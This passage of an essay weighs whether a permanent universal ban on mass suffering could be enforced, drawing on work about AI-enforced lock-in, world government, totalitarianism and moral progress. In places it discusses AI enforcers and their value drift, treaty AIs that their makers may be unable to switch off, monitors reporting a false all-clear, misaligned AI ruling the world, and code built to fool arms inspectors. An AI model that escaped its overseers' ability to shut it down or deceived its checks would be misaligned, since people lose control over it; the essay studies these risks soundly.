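An institution set up to prevent suffering faces a further difficulty, because its AIs might be able to suffer. The paper acknowledges that some of these methods would raise severe ethical problems if used on human minds. An enforcer that tested its loyalty to the rule by putting billions of sentient copies through stressful simulations could break that rule in the process. According to the paper, designers might well be able to make AIs that such treatment doesn't harm, but the founders would have to establish this before relying on it.

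### What the argument assumes, and how confident its authors are

All this requires solving the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI to pursue the goals its designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only a relatively easy version, in which the AI can have roughly human ability and its values need only be close to the founders'. A dominant institution could also ban competing AI, which would allow it to use slow and expensive alignment methods.

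Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much more pessimistic. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, summarises the core argument of their book as the claim that knowing how a mind was trained tells you little about what it will want outside that training. If that is right, a million-year institution would struggle to keep a rule in force, since most of what it meets will be unlike anything its founders could have tested. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that enough time and effort could probably solve the problem, which is compatible with thinking that people will run out of time. If they do, the paper predicts that misaligned AI will rule the world. That outcome could also be stable, but it would not enforce any rule that people chose.

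The other large assumption is that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers would agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. Its position would then be very strong. Natural disasters threaten civilisation mainly by throwing up enough dust to block sunlight for a few years, and an institution with other sources of energy could survive that. It could build loyal AIs in far greater numbers than its opponents. It would then need only enough surveillance to stop others from making weapons of mass destruction, building a rival of similar strength, or leaving for regions it did not control.

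The authors consider the arguments about storage and outside disruption solid, and are somewhat less sure about alignment and drift. They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable for millions of years on Earth. They think stability for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible if no aliens intervene, and would give it at least a 20 per cent chance.

Their confidence about Earth depends partly on the option of complete stagnation. If nothing ever changes, there is little to learn, so there is little reason for values to drift. But a society that stopped developing too early could not police a thousand star systems or leave Earth before the expanding Sun made the planet uninhabitable. The estimate for a trillion years is more relevant to those systems, because lasting that long requires space travel and some technological progress.

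The institution could start out imperfect. It might first make itself stable for a few decades, then use that time to become stable for centuries, and so on. Its rate of risk could then keep falling, as indefinite survival requires. It would still have to avoid a fatal mistake in the early decades, when its methods were least reliable.

### Is one prohibition easier to preserve?

A ban on mass suffering does not require every value to stay fixed. People could change their religion, their politics and their idea of a good life many times and still support the ban, though for different reasons.

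The main advantage of the ban over a full set of values is that its enforcer has fewer judgements to make. The enforcer only has to decide whether something breaks the ban, while an institution with a full set of values has to compare all the possible uses of its resources. The ban's wording would also fit in a few hundred bytes, but this is a minor advantage because five copies of every bit can protect a petabyte of data.

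The enforcer's aims are also less likely to conflict. *AGI and Lock-in* describes an institution that wants to keep its power, obey a certain population, and interfere as little as possible with that population's beliefs. If a new technology leads that population to want a different government, the institution has to give up at least one of these aims. An enforcer told to uphold a ban and otherwise leave people free could face a similar conflict only if their choices threatened the ban.

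Applying the ban to new cases is harder. The paper points out that a system meant to prevent the use of weapons of mass destruction only has to stop all the egregious uses while interfering with very few normal activities. It can decide some borderline cases differently from how its creators would have. This tolerance suits a ban on suffering less well, because it may be unclear whether a program can suffer, whereas everyone can recognise the destruction of a city.

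Suppose the founders believed that only minds similar to animal brains could suffer. Ten thousand years later, researchers find strong evidence that much simpler programs can suffer too. A fresh copy of the original judge would have to learn the new science before deciding whether to extend the ban to them. If it extended the ban, it might be applying the old goal to new facts, or learning the science might have changed its values. If it refused, the ban would keep its original meaning but fail to serve its purpose. Resets and votes cannot settle this unless the judge knows why the founders wanted the ban, so there is a reason to preserve their minds or detailed records of their reasoning along with the text.

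Someone in the discussion of *AGI and Lock-in* described how a bad argument could corrupt a goal without damaging the record of it. In their example, a civilisation is devoted to maximising pleasure, and one of its AIs finds an argument that a new design produces pleasure twice as efficiently. The design really produces something else, but the argument seems convincing because of a flaw in the way all the AIs reason. A ban on suffering has the same weakness. If the AIs accepted a false proof that a certain kind of worker feels no pain, the ban would no longer protect billions of those workers, even though every copy of it was intact.

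The reply was that a civilisation could repeat its reasoning under many conditions and have many different people and AIs review it. A civilisation that wanted to take no chances could give most AIs narrow jobs, let a few develop technology, and allow none to do anything resembling ethics, though the person replying said this seemed a bad idea. The critic also doubted that technology and philosophy are so easy to separate, since using a new technology safely often depends on philosophical questions. Under a ban on suffering, engineers who build new kinds of minds would need to know which of them can suffer, so an institution that stopped inquiry into that question would have to stop building such minds or risk getting the answer wrong.

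### Rivals, selection and distance

Karnofsky made lock-in part of his case that this century may be the most important in history. But he calls it a weak point, describes his main treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy", and says he is far from confident in his thinking. His main doubt is about competition between societies, which could still attack one another even if technology removed ageing and disorder.

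He suggests three ways this threat might end. Whoever first developed AI that automates research might make centuries' worth of progress within months and take control of the world. The great powers might divide the galaxy and commit to leaving one another alone. Or space settlements might turn out to be easier to defend than to attack. He treats all three as routes to lock-in, but they have very different implications for a universal ban. A single power in control could impose the ban everywhere. A divided galaxy, or one full of secure settlements, might be just as stable while protecting rulers who allowed mass suffering, so a common ban would have to be part of the original agreement.

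Karnofsky thinks that even if nobody ends the competition, its results might be predictable, with the most ambitious and aggressive digital beings filling most of the galaxy. That would be stable in a sense, but the opposite of what the ban's supporters want.

Carlsmith doubts that anyone can suppress competition completely, even inside a single institution. Selection happens at every level of organisation, and he asks whether a controller would have to stop all of it and what that would mean. Suppose AI inspectors enforce a ban, and local offices copy the ones that finish the most cases. Inspectors that overlook difficult cases finish more, so after many rounds of copying, enforcement may become lax even if there is no outside rival and nobody decides to relax it.

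Resets are a good answer to this example, because selection needs changes that carry over from one round to the next, and restoring the original erases those changes. But the institution would also have to reset or check the rules for choosing inspectors, the software they use and the habits of the offices that employ them. It cannot reset everything and still learn from experience. Carlsmith also questions the assumption that technology will eventually reach a peak after which people can do whatever they like with the world. If inventions keep coming, the institution has to keep adapting to them.

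Distance also makes faithful interpretation harder. *AGI and Lock-in* tentatively suggests that an institution with a complex goal should have a central source interpret it, as far as communication allows. The centre could put great effort into getting each answer right and settle unclear cases for everyone. But messages between stars are so slow that each distant system would need judges able to decide for themselves. Even if these judges all started as identical copies, they could come to disagree after learning from different local events. The paper warns that separate interpreters are more likely to end up with slightly different values, which could lead to conflict.

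Each system could use thousands of judges, so that random errors almost never affected a verdict. The remaining danger is that local conditions mislead most of the judges at once, and the centre learns of it too late to prevent the harm. An institution could survive many such failures and correct each one, but a guarantee that mass suffering never happens anywhere would already have failed. The paper expresses confidence that institutions can survive and stay competent, which makes eventual correction much more plausible than a guarantee of prevention.

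Finnveden and colleagues treat aliens as the most serious exception, because an alien civilisation could already be stronger than ours when the two met. In the models they cite, the first sighting of another civilisation is billions of years away, even on assumptions favourable to alien life, so aliens probably wouldn't disturb a rule that had to last only a few million years. Carlsmith suspects life is so rare that there may be nobody within reach. He concedes that if fully developed power-seeking civilisations do exist, a civilisation that had restrained its own competitiveness would lose to them or get caught in wasteful arms races. If occupied territory proved easy to defend, the restrained civilisation could at least keep its ban within its own borders.

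## Does a global rule need a single authority?

The fourth premise of the case for central constraint is that only a central authority, a distinct body with power over everyone else, could keep a universal prohibition in force. This is much stronger than claiming that the prohibition needs a singleton, because a singleton can be a set of shared values with nobody in command.

### A singleton without a ruler

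Even the weaker claim is not quite true by definition. Suppose the rulers of a thousand star systems all abhor torture but agree about nothing else, and none of them has power over the others. Bostrom counts a moral code as a singleton only if it coordinates action across the whole of society, and one shared prohibition is too little to do that. A ban could therefore hold everywhere without even a singleton, though this would take either great luck or a strong tendency for very different cultures to reach the same conclusion.

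Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to the growth of political organisation from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies. But he thinks wider use of cryptography could hinder singletons that rely on strong central control, so his forecast gives little reason to expect a central authority in particular.

A moral code that rewards those who join it would not need a ruler, but it might work badly in space. Existing global bodies use similar incentives. Assadi's example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it believes are trying to build weapons. This works only on countries that want the help. A star system with its own energy, materials and computers may want nothing from its neighbours, so a boycott would do its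 ruler little harm.

### Assadi's three ways out of competition

Assadi examines what could prevent an "evolutionary future", in which competition makes the world differ persistently and significantly from what the dominant actors would have chosen if they could have decided beforehand. A compromise that fully satisfies nobody still counts as chosen if they might have agreed to it. So does competition that somebody sets up on purpose, such as an election. An evolutionary future could be good or bad.

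His historical example is agriculture. Farming produces more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers became more numerous and tended to win when they fought foragers over territory. Over thousands of years, the foragers had to move away, die or take up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than foragers. The writer Jared Diamond called the change humanity's worst mistake, but Assadi objects that it was not really a mistake because nobody chose it. People in the Stone Age could not coordinate across the world.

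Modern societies seem freer to choose. Assadi mentions countries that restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and using more of it could make them more competitive. He suspects this freedom may be temporary. People today live far above subsistence, and technology changes too quickly for competition to eliminate every inefficient institution. If growth and invention eventually stop, competition will have time to eliminate them.

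His model consists of three questions. Will there be a world government that can ban competitively useful but unwanted practices? If not, will separate powers coordinate strongly enough to ban them by agreement? If they will not, will defenders have such a large advantage that each society can safely ignore its rivals? If the answer to all three is no, he sees no way to avoid an evolutionary future. Provided humanity survives long enough, this gives

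P(evolutionary future) ≥ *g* × *c* × *d*,

where *g* is the probability that there is no world government, *c* the probability that there is no strong coordination either, given no world government, and *d* the probability that defenders have no strong advantage, given that both are absent. Assadi does not argue for particular values. If each is 50 per cent, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least 12.5 per cent. To bring this minimum below 1 per cent with three equal values, someone would need to be nearly 80 per cent confident of each remedy.

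The true probability could be much higher than the minimum, because a world government might do nothing about competition, or might not last. Even one that lasted a million years would rule for only a small part of the time Earth will remain habitable.

### Whether these remedies reach inside a territory

Ending competition would remove only one cause of suffering. Employers who use miserable workers only because their rivals do could then stop. But it would make no difference to a ruler who enjoys cruelty, or to one who has never wondered whether the workers can suffer. The dominant actors could even choose a future with mass suffering, and that future would not be evolutionary in Assadi's terms.

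A world government could intervene by force anywhere within its reach, but whether it would do so depends on its aims. If its founders wanted only to prevent arms races, its inspectors would look for weapons and might never check what else people were running on their computers.

Strong coordination works best when cheating hurts the other parties. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting places, then moved along one spot each day. They monitored and enforced the rules themselves, with no outside authority. Anyone who took the wrong spot was taking the catch of another fisher, who was there to complain. Assadi's other example, the international campaign against ozone-damaging chemicals, protected something that every country shares.

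Captive minds are not parties to any agreement, and their suffering does not harm the neighbouring rulers. The neighbours would have a selfish reason to act only if the offender gained a competitive advantage from that suffering. Otherwise they would have to act out of concern for the victims.

Even weak concern may be enough if many people share it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy and can spend its resources either on themselves or on something that everyone values. If each person values a unit spent on the common good, by anyone, a thousandth as much as a unit spent on themselves, nobody would contribute alone. But if all million people contribute one unit, each gets a benefit worth 1,000 units to them after giving up only one. Forethought tentatively concludes that it would be better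 to distribute power relatively widely while improving people's ability to coordinate. If enough rulers care a little about captive minds, a similar agreement could protect those minds, though it wouldn't bind any ruler who refused to sign.

Strong defence is the only one of Assadi's remedies that requires no common institution, but it is also the least useful against suffering, because it also protects societies that inflict suffering. He suggests that the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farming peoples had no ships that could reach them. The sea would have protected them just as well if they had kept slaves.

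### Making dangerous actors weaker, fewer or more alike

Stone (2026), in *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, considers how to prevent the galaxy-ending disasters he had warned of a year earlier. He thinks such disasters become inevitable when the actors in space are powerful enough to cause them, divergent (able to act independently and develop different values) and abundant. Removing any one of these features would reduce the danger. His proposals concern disasters like vacuum decay, and some would do little to prevent suffering.

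Stone suggests making actors less powerful by capping the resources each may own at less than the smallest amount that could cause a disaster. This might work against vacuum decay if triggering it takes the energy of a hundred stars, but causing suffering takes far less. If one star could support 10<sup>25</sup> minds, as Bostrom estimates, tormenting a hundred billion of them would use only one part in a hundred trillion of the star's capacity. A cap could not rule that out if it left people with even a small fraction of a star system.

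To limit the number of independent actors, people could send out only machines that gather energy and let nobody with independent power live beyond the home system. Alternatively, people could spread, but only within virtual worlds from which they cannot affect anything outside. Either plan might prevent people from harming the rest of the galaxy. But a virtual world is an obvious place to create suffering minds, so the machines that maintain it would also have to control what people do inside, which would make them a central authority for everyone living there.

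Stone thinks divergence is probably the easiest feature to change. Every new system could start with the same AI and receive updates from a central source about newly discovered dangers and better moral theories. Civilisations might also converge without one, if they are all likely to discover the same moral truths or if they inherit similar machines. He regards such convergence as one of the strongest reasons to worry less about his hypothesis.

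This is the most promising of his approaches for preventing suffering, since people who do not want to cause suffering need little policing. But similar actors make similar mistakes, so every system may misjudge the same kind of suffering program. Stone also worries that a central source would be a dangerous single point of failure. As a partial remedy, *AGI and Lock-in* proposes having several interpreters settle their disagreements before anyone uses their answer more widely.

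### Four ways to enforce a ban

If some rulers still want to break the ban, somebody or something has to stop them. The table compares how four arrangements might apply to suffering.

| Arrangement | Who detects an offence | Who decides | Who enforces | If the enforcer defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central enforcer, with resource caps on everyone else | Its inspectors | The enforcer, perhaps with a council | The enforcer | Nobody else is strong enough to stop it |
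| Mutual enforcement by peers | Neighbours | The neighbours, by agreement | A coalition of neighbours | The others can continue until too many leave |
| Monitoring built into shared infrastructure | Monitors in every system | Local people or the monitors, under fixed rules | Whoever responds, or the monitors themselves | Offences continue behind a false all-clear |
| AI built jointly to enforce a treaty | The AI | The AI, under the treaty's terms | The AI, armed by the parties | The parties may be unable to switch it off |

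In Stone's version of the first arrangement, only the enforcer is allowed enough resources to defeat an actor that exceeds its cap. It has to spread its forces widely enough to respond quickly while keeping enough of them together to win. Other actors might evade the caps by combining their resources, so the enforcer would probably have to supervise their communications and alliances. Stone suggests a council might oversee the enforcer, but he still worries about corruption and value drift.

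He also considers having the civilisations enforce the caps on one another. If one grew too large, the others would have a selfish reason to contain it, since it might come to dominate them. But he expects this system to fail often among billions of civilisations with different values, because a few could decide the limit was foolish and combine their resources. Civilisations would not even have that selfish reason to enforce a ban on suffering.

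Peers may also lack the strength to enforce the ban. Suppose it takes *r* times a defender's resources to conquer a star system, and *m* of *N* equal systems break the ban and defend one another. Even acting together, the other systems can win only if *N* − *m* is at least *rm*, so *m* can be at most *N*/(*r* + 1). With a thousand systems, they could overcome up to 90 offenders if *r* is 10, but none if *r* is 1,000.

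A central enforcer would have the same difficulty. With *r* at 1,000, it would need a thousand times the resources of a single capped system to conquer it, or about half of all the resources in a civilisation of a thousand such systems. If defence is that easy, conquest is a very poor way for anyone to enforce a ban.

Monitors already inside each system would not need to invade it. Stone quotes a proposal by Jacob Watts for a distributed machine intelligence that would look for signs of a particular danger and immediately delete everything else it saw. It would have little power beyond alerting others. Stone thinks the idea is practical, given very advanced technology, because the monitors could give warning long before anyone finished building the equipment for a disaster.

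An alarm does less for captive minds if the nearest help is centuries away. To protect them, the monitors would have to recognise suffering in a running program and be able to shut the program down. This would give them power over the local ruler on this one matter, but they would not need orders from a distant capital, and the monitors in one system would have no power over any other.

This possibility is the best reason to doubt the fourth premise. A ban on suffering needs an enforcer in each territory that the local ruler cannot overrule, but these enforcers need not form one body. Somebody would still have to design them and persuade or compel every group of settlers to take them along. A ruler who can build computers from raw materials could also build some without monitors, so the monitors would have to watch the factories as well. If they lost control in one system, there might be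 nobody outside it who could restore control.

### Agreements that nobody can back out of

Voluntary arrangements often fail because the parties cannot bind themselves to keep them. Assadi, drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, describes two countries which agree that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They could avoid fighting by giving it 60 per cent of the disputed resources. But those resources would make it stronger, and it might then demand more. So the second country may prefer to fight now, even though both would be better off with a lasting division.

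One remedy is to make each party hand over a deposit in advance. Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed this for climate treaties, and Assadi thinks it could work for other agreements. Suppose a ruler has deposited 10 units of resources, would gain 5 by using suffering workers, and loses the deposit if caught. A selfish ruler will comply as long as the chance of detection is above 50 per cent, but a ruler who values cruelty at more than 10 units will break the rule even if detection is certain. Somebody trustworthy also has to hold the deposit.

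Advanced AI might offer a stronger commitment. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that rivals with serious disagreements could jointly design AI systems to pursue a compromise among their goals, and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. A party that later changed its mind could not back out of the deal. They present the idea as speculative, and it depends on the rivals being able to check the systems they built.

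Assadi discusses a similar idea from Bostrom and Shulman, "treaty bots" that would enforce agreements by themselves, and gives a good reason for caution. The Underhanded C Contest challenges programmers to write code that looks harmless to expert judges but secretly misbehaves. In 2015 its organisers worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative on a disarmament scenario. The program had to compare radiation measurements from an object with those from a real warhead and report only whether they were similar enough. The winning entry changed how many bytes of data the program analysed during a real inspection, so that an object containing very little fissile material could pass as a warhead. A country using it could get credit for dismantling fake weapons while keeping real ones.

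A programming language that allows mathematical proofs about code might have prevented that trick, though people could still misunderstand what they had proved. A detector for suffering would be even harder to check. Weapons inspectors can compare an object with a real warhead, but there is no agreed example of a suffering program to compare other programs with.

Assadi is not convinced that advanced AIs will solve the problem by showing one another their code, as some futurists expect. If those systems are much larger versions of present machine-learning models, their code may be no easier for them to understand than our brains are for us.

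A treaty AI that none of the parties could defeat would be a central authority, even if they could trust it. Unlike with a conqueror's government, all the parties would have agreed to its rules, but a ruler who later wanted to leave would be no freer to do so than under a conqueror. If the parties instead put a separate copy in each system, and no copy could command the others, the arrangement would be closer to the local monitors.

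### Universal bans in international law

International law already has universal prohibitions without a world government. Under Article 53 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when the parties conclude it. A peremptory norm is one that the international community of states as a whole accepts as allowing no exceptions, and that only a later norm of the same kind can change. Standard examples include the bans on torture, slavery and genocide, so two governments cannot make a valid treaty to trade in slaves.

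People break these rules on an enormous scale, though nobody has a complete count of the violations. In 2014, Amnesty International said it had reported torture or other ill-treatment in 141 countries over five years. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that about 50 million people, or roughly one in 160, were living in modern slavery in 2021. That figure includes forced marriage, so it covers more than the traditional legal idea of slavery. In 1994, killers in Rwanda murdered hundreds of thousands of people in about a hundred days, although the country had joined the Genocide Convention and United Nations peacekeepers were there.

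Enforcement is much weaker than the rules. Article 53 voids treaties that conflict with peremptory norms, but it provides no means of rescuing a prisoner. In 2006 the International Court of Justice held that the involvement of a peremptory norm does not by itself let the court hear a case against a state that has not accepted its jurisdiction. Other states can impose sanctions or intervene, but they often have reasons not to.

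The bans may still do some good. Owning human beings was once legal in much of the world, and no state's law now recognises it. It is hard to say how much peremptory norms contributed to that change, since most countries had abolished slavery before 1969. The bans are nearly universal in law but very far from universal in practice, so they do not create a global stable property.

Their failure only partly supports the fourth premise. It shows that near-universal agreement on a rule is not enough without reliable enforcement, but not that the enforcement has to be central. Torturers are often police officers, soldiers or prison guards, so in many countries the government that is supposed to enforce the ban is itself violating it.

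### Whether world governance is coming anyway

In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a working paper from the Institute for Futures Studies in Sweden, Jebari and Adler (2025) argue that humanity will probably unite under some form of world governance if it avoids extinction. They define world governance as a set of global institutions that greatly reduces the risk of war between states, holds accepted authority to settle disputes, and makes cooperation much easier. It could be a world state or a loose union of sovereign countries.

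They draw on three schools of thought in international relations:

- Realists explain what states do by their need for security. After 1945 some of them concluded that nuclear weapons made independent states too dangerous. Daniel Deudney rejects a world state but expects institutions that divide control of such weapons among several authorities, so that none can use them alone.
- Constructivists emphasise ideas such as honour and recognition. Alexander Wendt argues that people and states want a guaranteed right to recognition as equals, and that only a world state can enforce it. He guesses that one will form within about 200 years.
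- Liberals expect trade, international institutions and democracy to reinforce one another until war becomes nearly impossible, as it has among members of the European Union.

Jebari and Adler note that world trade grew from about 25 per cent of global output in 1972 to 63 per cent in 2022. This growth is modest evidence at best, since trade also grew rapidly in the decades before the First World War.

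Jebari and Adler's main critic is the realist John Mearsheimer, who argues that international institutions only reflect the interests of powerful states, and that oceans make it too hard for one country to dominate the world. Jebari and Adler leave the first objection to liberal theorists. They answer the second by pointing to nuclear-powered fleets, long-range drones and cyberwarfare, which make distance a much smaller obstacle than it was for the British Empire. This reply is reasonable for Earth, but the distances between stars are a far greater obstacle than any ocean.

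The forecast also covers so many arrangements that it provides little evidence about whether a central authority is likely. Some of these arrangements would not protect people from their own governments. Jebari and Adler are concerned with extinction, and the benefits they describe come mostly from less war, fewer arms races and better cooperation. A union of states could achieve all of these while each member treated its own captives however it liked. Jebari and Adler cite Deudney's view that his system would be stable at least as long as Earth is the only geopolitical actor, which would no longer be true if there were independent space settlements.

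### Rivalry can be permanent too

A world without a central authority could still be locked into military competition. A state that disarms alone risks conquest, and few powerful states would willingly hand their armies to a higher body. Each therefore keeps arming, even if all of them would be safer with fewer weapons. Revolutions and elections may replace every government without ending the competition, because the new governments face the same dangers as the old ones.

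Europe's history is strong evidence that rivalry between states can end without a conqueror uniting them. Its major powers fought one another for centuries, and most of them now belong to a union in which war between members is hard to imagine. For rivalry to last forever, something would have to prevent this kind of change. It is easier to see how a world dictatorship could prevent change, since it could watch its opponents and control who came to power next.

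As an example of lock-in, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a future in which many independent groups send waves of space colonists in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently impossible. France and Germany could negotiate across a shared border and begin by pooling their coal and steel, but settlers a thousand light-years apart would wait two thousand years for a reply to a proposal.

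## The danger of fixing one set of values

A central authority might be able to end a permanent rivalry between distant powers. The fifth premise of the case for creating one is that what it prevents outweighs what it risks. Its critics fear four different things:

- Someone captures the authority, or its own leaders turn it into a tyranny.
- It enforces a moral error that nobody can correct any longer.
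- It makes civilisation stagnant and uniform.
- It becomes the largest source of suffering, because nobody outside it can intervene.

A safeguard against one of these may do nothing about the others. An incorruptible authority, for instance, would go on enforcing its founders' mistakes.

### Tyranny without rivals

Caplan's chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008) is about how a totalitarian world order might become stable. In highlights from it that he posted on Econlib (2005), he wrote that the best thing about totalitarian regimes is that the main ones did not last very long. The future risk depends on whether they were bound to fail or the world was lucky. If it was luck, later tyrants could learn from their predecessors' mistakes.

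In Caplan's view, rival states could defeat these regimes in war and also made it hard for them to find reliable successors. Khrushchev undid much of Stalin's terror, and Deng Xiaoping began moving China towards a market economy after Mao's death. A regime that wanted to avoid such reversals would raise its future leaders in ignorance of how people live elsewhere. But such leaders will let the country fall dangerously behind its rivals, while leaders who know about the outside world may lose faith in the regime. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma.

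A totalitarian world government would not face the dilemma. Nobody could invade it, and it could keep its future leaders as ignorant as it liked because no competitor could exploit the resulting backwardness. Caplan concludes that the main dangers are political movement towards world government and any technology that solves the problem of succession. *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, also raises Bostrom's worry that people could not emigrate from a bad world government.

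The long-run risk of tyranny depends heavily on whether a tyranny can fall. Suppose that in any century a free country has a 1 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny, and a tyranny has a 20 per cent chance of falling. In the long run, the country spends 1/(1 + 20), or about 5 per cent, of its time under tyranny. A carefully designed world government might have only a 0.1 per cent chance per century of becoming a tyranny. But if that tyranny never falls, there is a 63 per cent chance that the world is living under it after 100,000 years, and the chance keeps rising. The founders could keep this chance low by making the risk of capture shrink fast enough, but the methods they used to entrench a good government would also help anyone who captured it early to stay in power.

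Totalitarian capture may begin with a real emergency. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes Caplan's view that fascism and communism were built on the claim that a grave danger demanded great sacrifices. A technology that let a few terrorists start a catastrophic pandemic might lead governments to unite and watch everyone. In a newer version, 80,000 Hours grants that the world may need monitoring and enforcement to stop the misuse of powerful technologies, but warns that totalitarians could capture the institutions responsible. Better lie detectors would help them keep control by letting them remove every official who did not truly believe in the regime.

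Herb Kahler, commenting on Caplan's Econlib post, argued that a planned world democracy would be safer than Caplan supposes. Its constitution could divide power, and a would-be dictator would have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse for emergency powers. Another reader replied that governments already disregard their constitutions and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere to go. Kahler is right that foreign enemies have been useful to dictators, but an authority created to prevent a catastrophe could always seek emergency powers by claiming that the catastrophe is close.

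In a later post on Econlib (2008), Caplan quoted his estimate of a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand. He admitted that this involved guesswork and said he had never lost sleep over it. 80,000 Hours thinks the risk is much lower, because most long-lasting forms of totalitarianism would not last forever. But Caplan's figure was for a regime that lasts a thousand years or more, so they disagree partly because they are estimating different things.

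His historical evidence is also thin. It comes from a handful of regimes within one century, most of which faced strong rivals throughout, so nobody has observed what happens to a totalitarian state without them. One of Caplan's readers suggested ancient Egypt as an example of how long a state can last when little outside it forces change, but Egypt also had civil wars and foreign conquerors. Technology may not favour rulers, since the internet and encrypted messages also help rebels, as Ord points out in a passage quoted by 80,000 Hours. Caplan shows that world government would remove an important check on tyranny, but not how likely tyranny would then be.

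### Moral errors that nobody can correct

An authority can do great harm without becoming corrupt. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Soares (2022) asks readers who see nothing wrong with locking in today's values to imagine that the Romans had locked in theirs. An honest and competent Roman authority that stayed faithful to its founders' values for two thousand years would still be returning runaway slaves to their owners.

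For a society to correct such an error, someone has to notice it, persuade others, and get the rules changed. An authority can keep people from noticing the error by controlling education, and from persuading others through censorship. Even if it allows free debate, it will never change the rules if its founders designed it to ignore the result.

MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that moral progress is not inevitable, which removes one reason to expect every authority to reach the right answer eventually. His main example is the abolition of slavery. Just before abolition, Britain's colonies produced more sugar than the rest of the world combined, which counts against the common assumption that slavery was dying because industry had made it unprofitable. Ending slavery raised the price of sugar in Britain by about half, and the government paid slave owners £20 million, or 40 per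 cent of the Treasury's annual spending. Britain also spent almost 2 per cent of its national income each year from 1807 to 1867 on suppressing other countries' slave trading.

MacAskill also finds no steady trend towards free labour. Chinese rulers reformed or abolished slavery several times, but it kept returning under new dynasties until 1909. Napoleon restored French colonial slavery eight years after the revolutionary government abolished it. During the Second World War, forced labourers made up about a quarter of Nazi Germany's workforce.

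Wyman-McCarthy (2023), a historian of antislavery, confirms in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that almost all recent scholarship at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable. He traces MacAskill's view largely to Christopher Brown's book *Moral Capital*. Brown argues that losing the American colonies made the British unusually receptive to proposals for reforming their empire. Evangelicals then took up abolition to make piety fashionable, and Quakers to strengthen their group identity. Brown attributes the role of chance mostly to circumstances, while MacAskill puts more weight on the activists' choices. Brown has also told 80,000 Hours that abolitionism might never have taken off if history had gone slightly differently.

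Not all historians go this far. David Eltis thinks the spread of liberal ideas in north-western Europe made abolition very likely, because people who believe in equal rights find it hard to keep defending slavery. MacAskill sees merit in both this view and Brown's. It is hard to tell which is right, because abolition essentially happened in a single wave that crossed the world, so nobody can compare independent civilisations to see how often they gave up slavery.

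Even on Eltis's view, timing matters a great deal. Wyman-McCarthy says that for most of the eighteenth century, most Britons who thought about the slave trade at all considered it unalterable. A world authority founded in 1750 on the prevailing opinion of the powerful would have protected slavery. The likelihood of abolition a century later would not have helped the slaves if nobody could then change the rule.

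But the history of abolition also provides an argument for central power. The movement could begin because a few activists in Britain were free to disagree with everyone else, but it spread partly because Britain had the world's strongest navy. British officials signed treaties with other European powers, sometimes paid bribes, and used warships to enforce the agreements. If moral progress depends on luck, people can lose it as easily as they gained it, which is a reason to make a ban on slavery permanent. The role of luck would then be a reason to want permanent safeguards as well as to fear permanent errors. Anyone who accepts both reasons will want to make as little as possible permanent beyond those safeguards.

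Soares thinks that if a small group builds the first AI capable of deciding civilisation's future, the group may have to use it to stop others from destroying the world, but should then hand the larger decisions to some process that leaves room for moral growth. He is optimistic about finding such a process. He argues that people competent enough to get that far would probably recognise the moral danger of their position, and that the serious researchers he knows of are already trying to avoid imposing their own views.

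This is weak reassurance, because it depends on the character of whoever holds power at the start. Those people may change once they have it, or lose it to somebody worse. Soares also guesses that starting the process from his own values instead of everyone's would make little or no difference, provided it worked out what people would want after far more thought. One of his reasons is that an idealised version of himself might choose to consult everyone else. But if reflection makes small initial differences grow, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect it might, it matters a great deal whose values the process starts from.

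Leaving the future open also carries a risk, because preserving the freedom of future people preserves their freedom to torture. A reader of Soares's essay had argued in talks that people should fight against bad futures instead of for a particular good one. He found suffering the hardest case, and the offer he would most dread was a button that would end suffering forever but also lock in his own opinions about what makes life good.

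### Stagnation and uniformity

People who propose a constraint on competition usually imagine their favourite version of it, but Carlsmith warns that they may get something else. He lists full totalitarianism, stagnation, incompetence, homogeneity, and the vices of guilds and monopolies, which protect themselves by keeping newcomers out. He also fears an end to growth, learning, exploration and experiment. Reformers have repeatedly found that governments work less well in practice than their designs promise.

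Stagnation could follow from the authority's ordinary work. If its task is to stop dangerous competitors from arising, it has to watch anything that might produce one, including new technology, population growth and settlement of new places. Carlsmith compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Most of the potential competitors may be harmless or much better than the authority, but it can't tell in advance which ones to fear. Even well-meaning officials will tend to forbid too much, because they will be blamed for any disaster they permit, while nobody will know what civilisation lost when they forbade something good.

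Uniformity also slows learning. Suppose that each new way of organising a society has a 1 per cent chance of being a great improvement. If a thousand independent systems each try a different one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.996 per cent, and the other systems can copy it. A uniform civilisation that tries one at a time will need a hundred attempts on average, and every failure will affect everyone. A tolerant authority could also allow a thousand experiments, but it would probably forbid experiments with values it considered dangerous, which are the ones that might reveal its mistakes.

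Incompetence is easier to fix when someone else can take over. A reader of Hanson's blog observed that firms seem to age like animals, as founders leave and the people who remain become arrogant, bureaucratic and complacent. In a market, a declining firm eventually loses its customers to a better one. Nobody can replace a failing world authority in this way, and people who have never known anything else may not realise how badly it performs.

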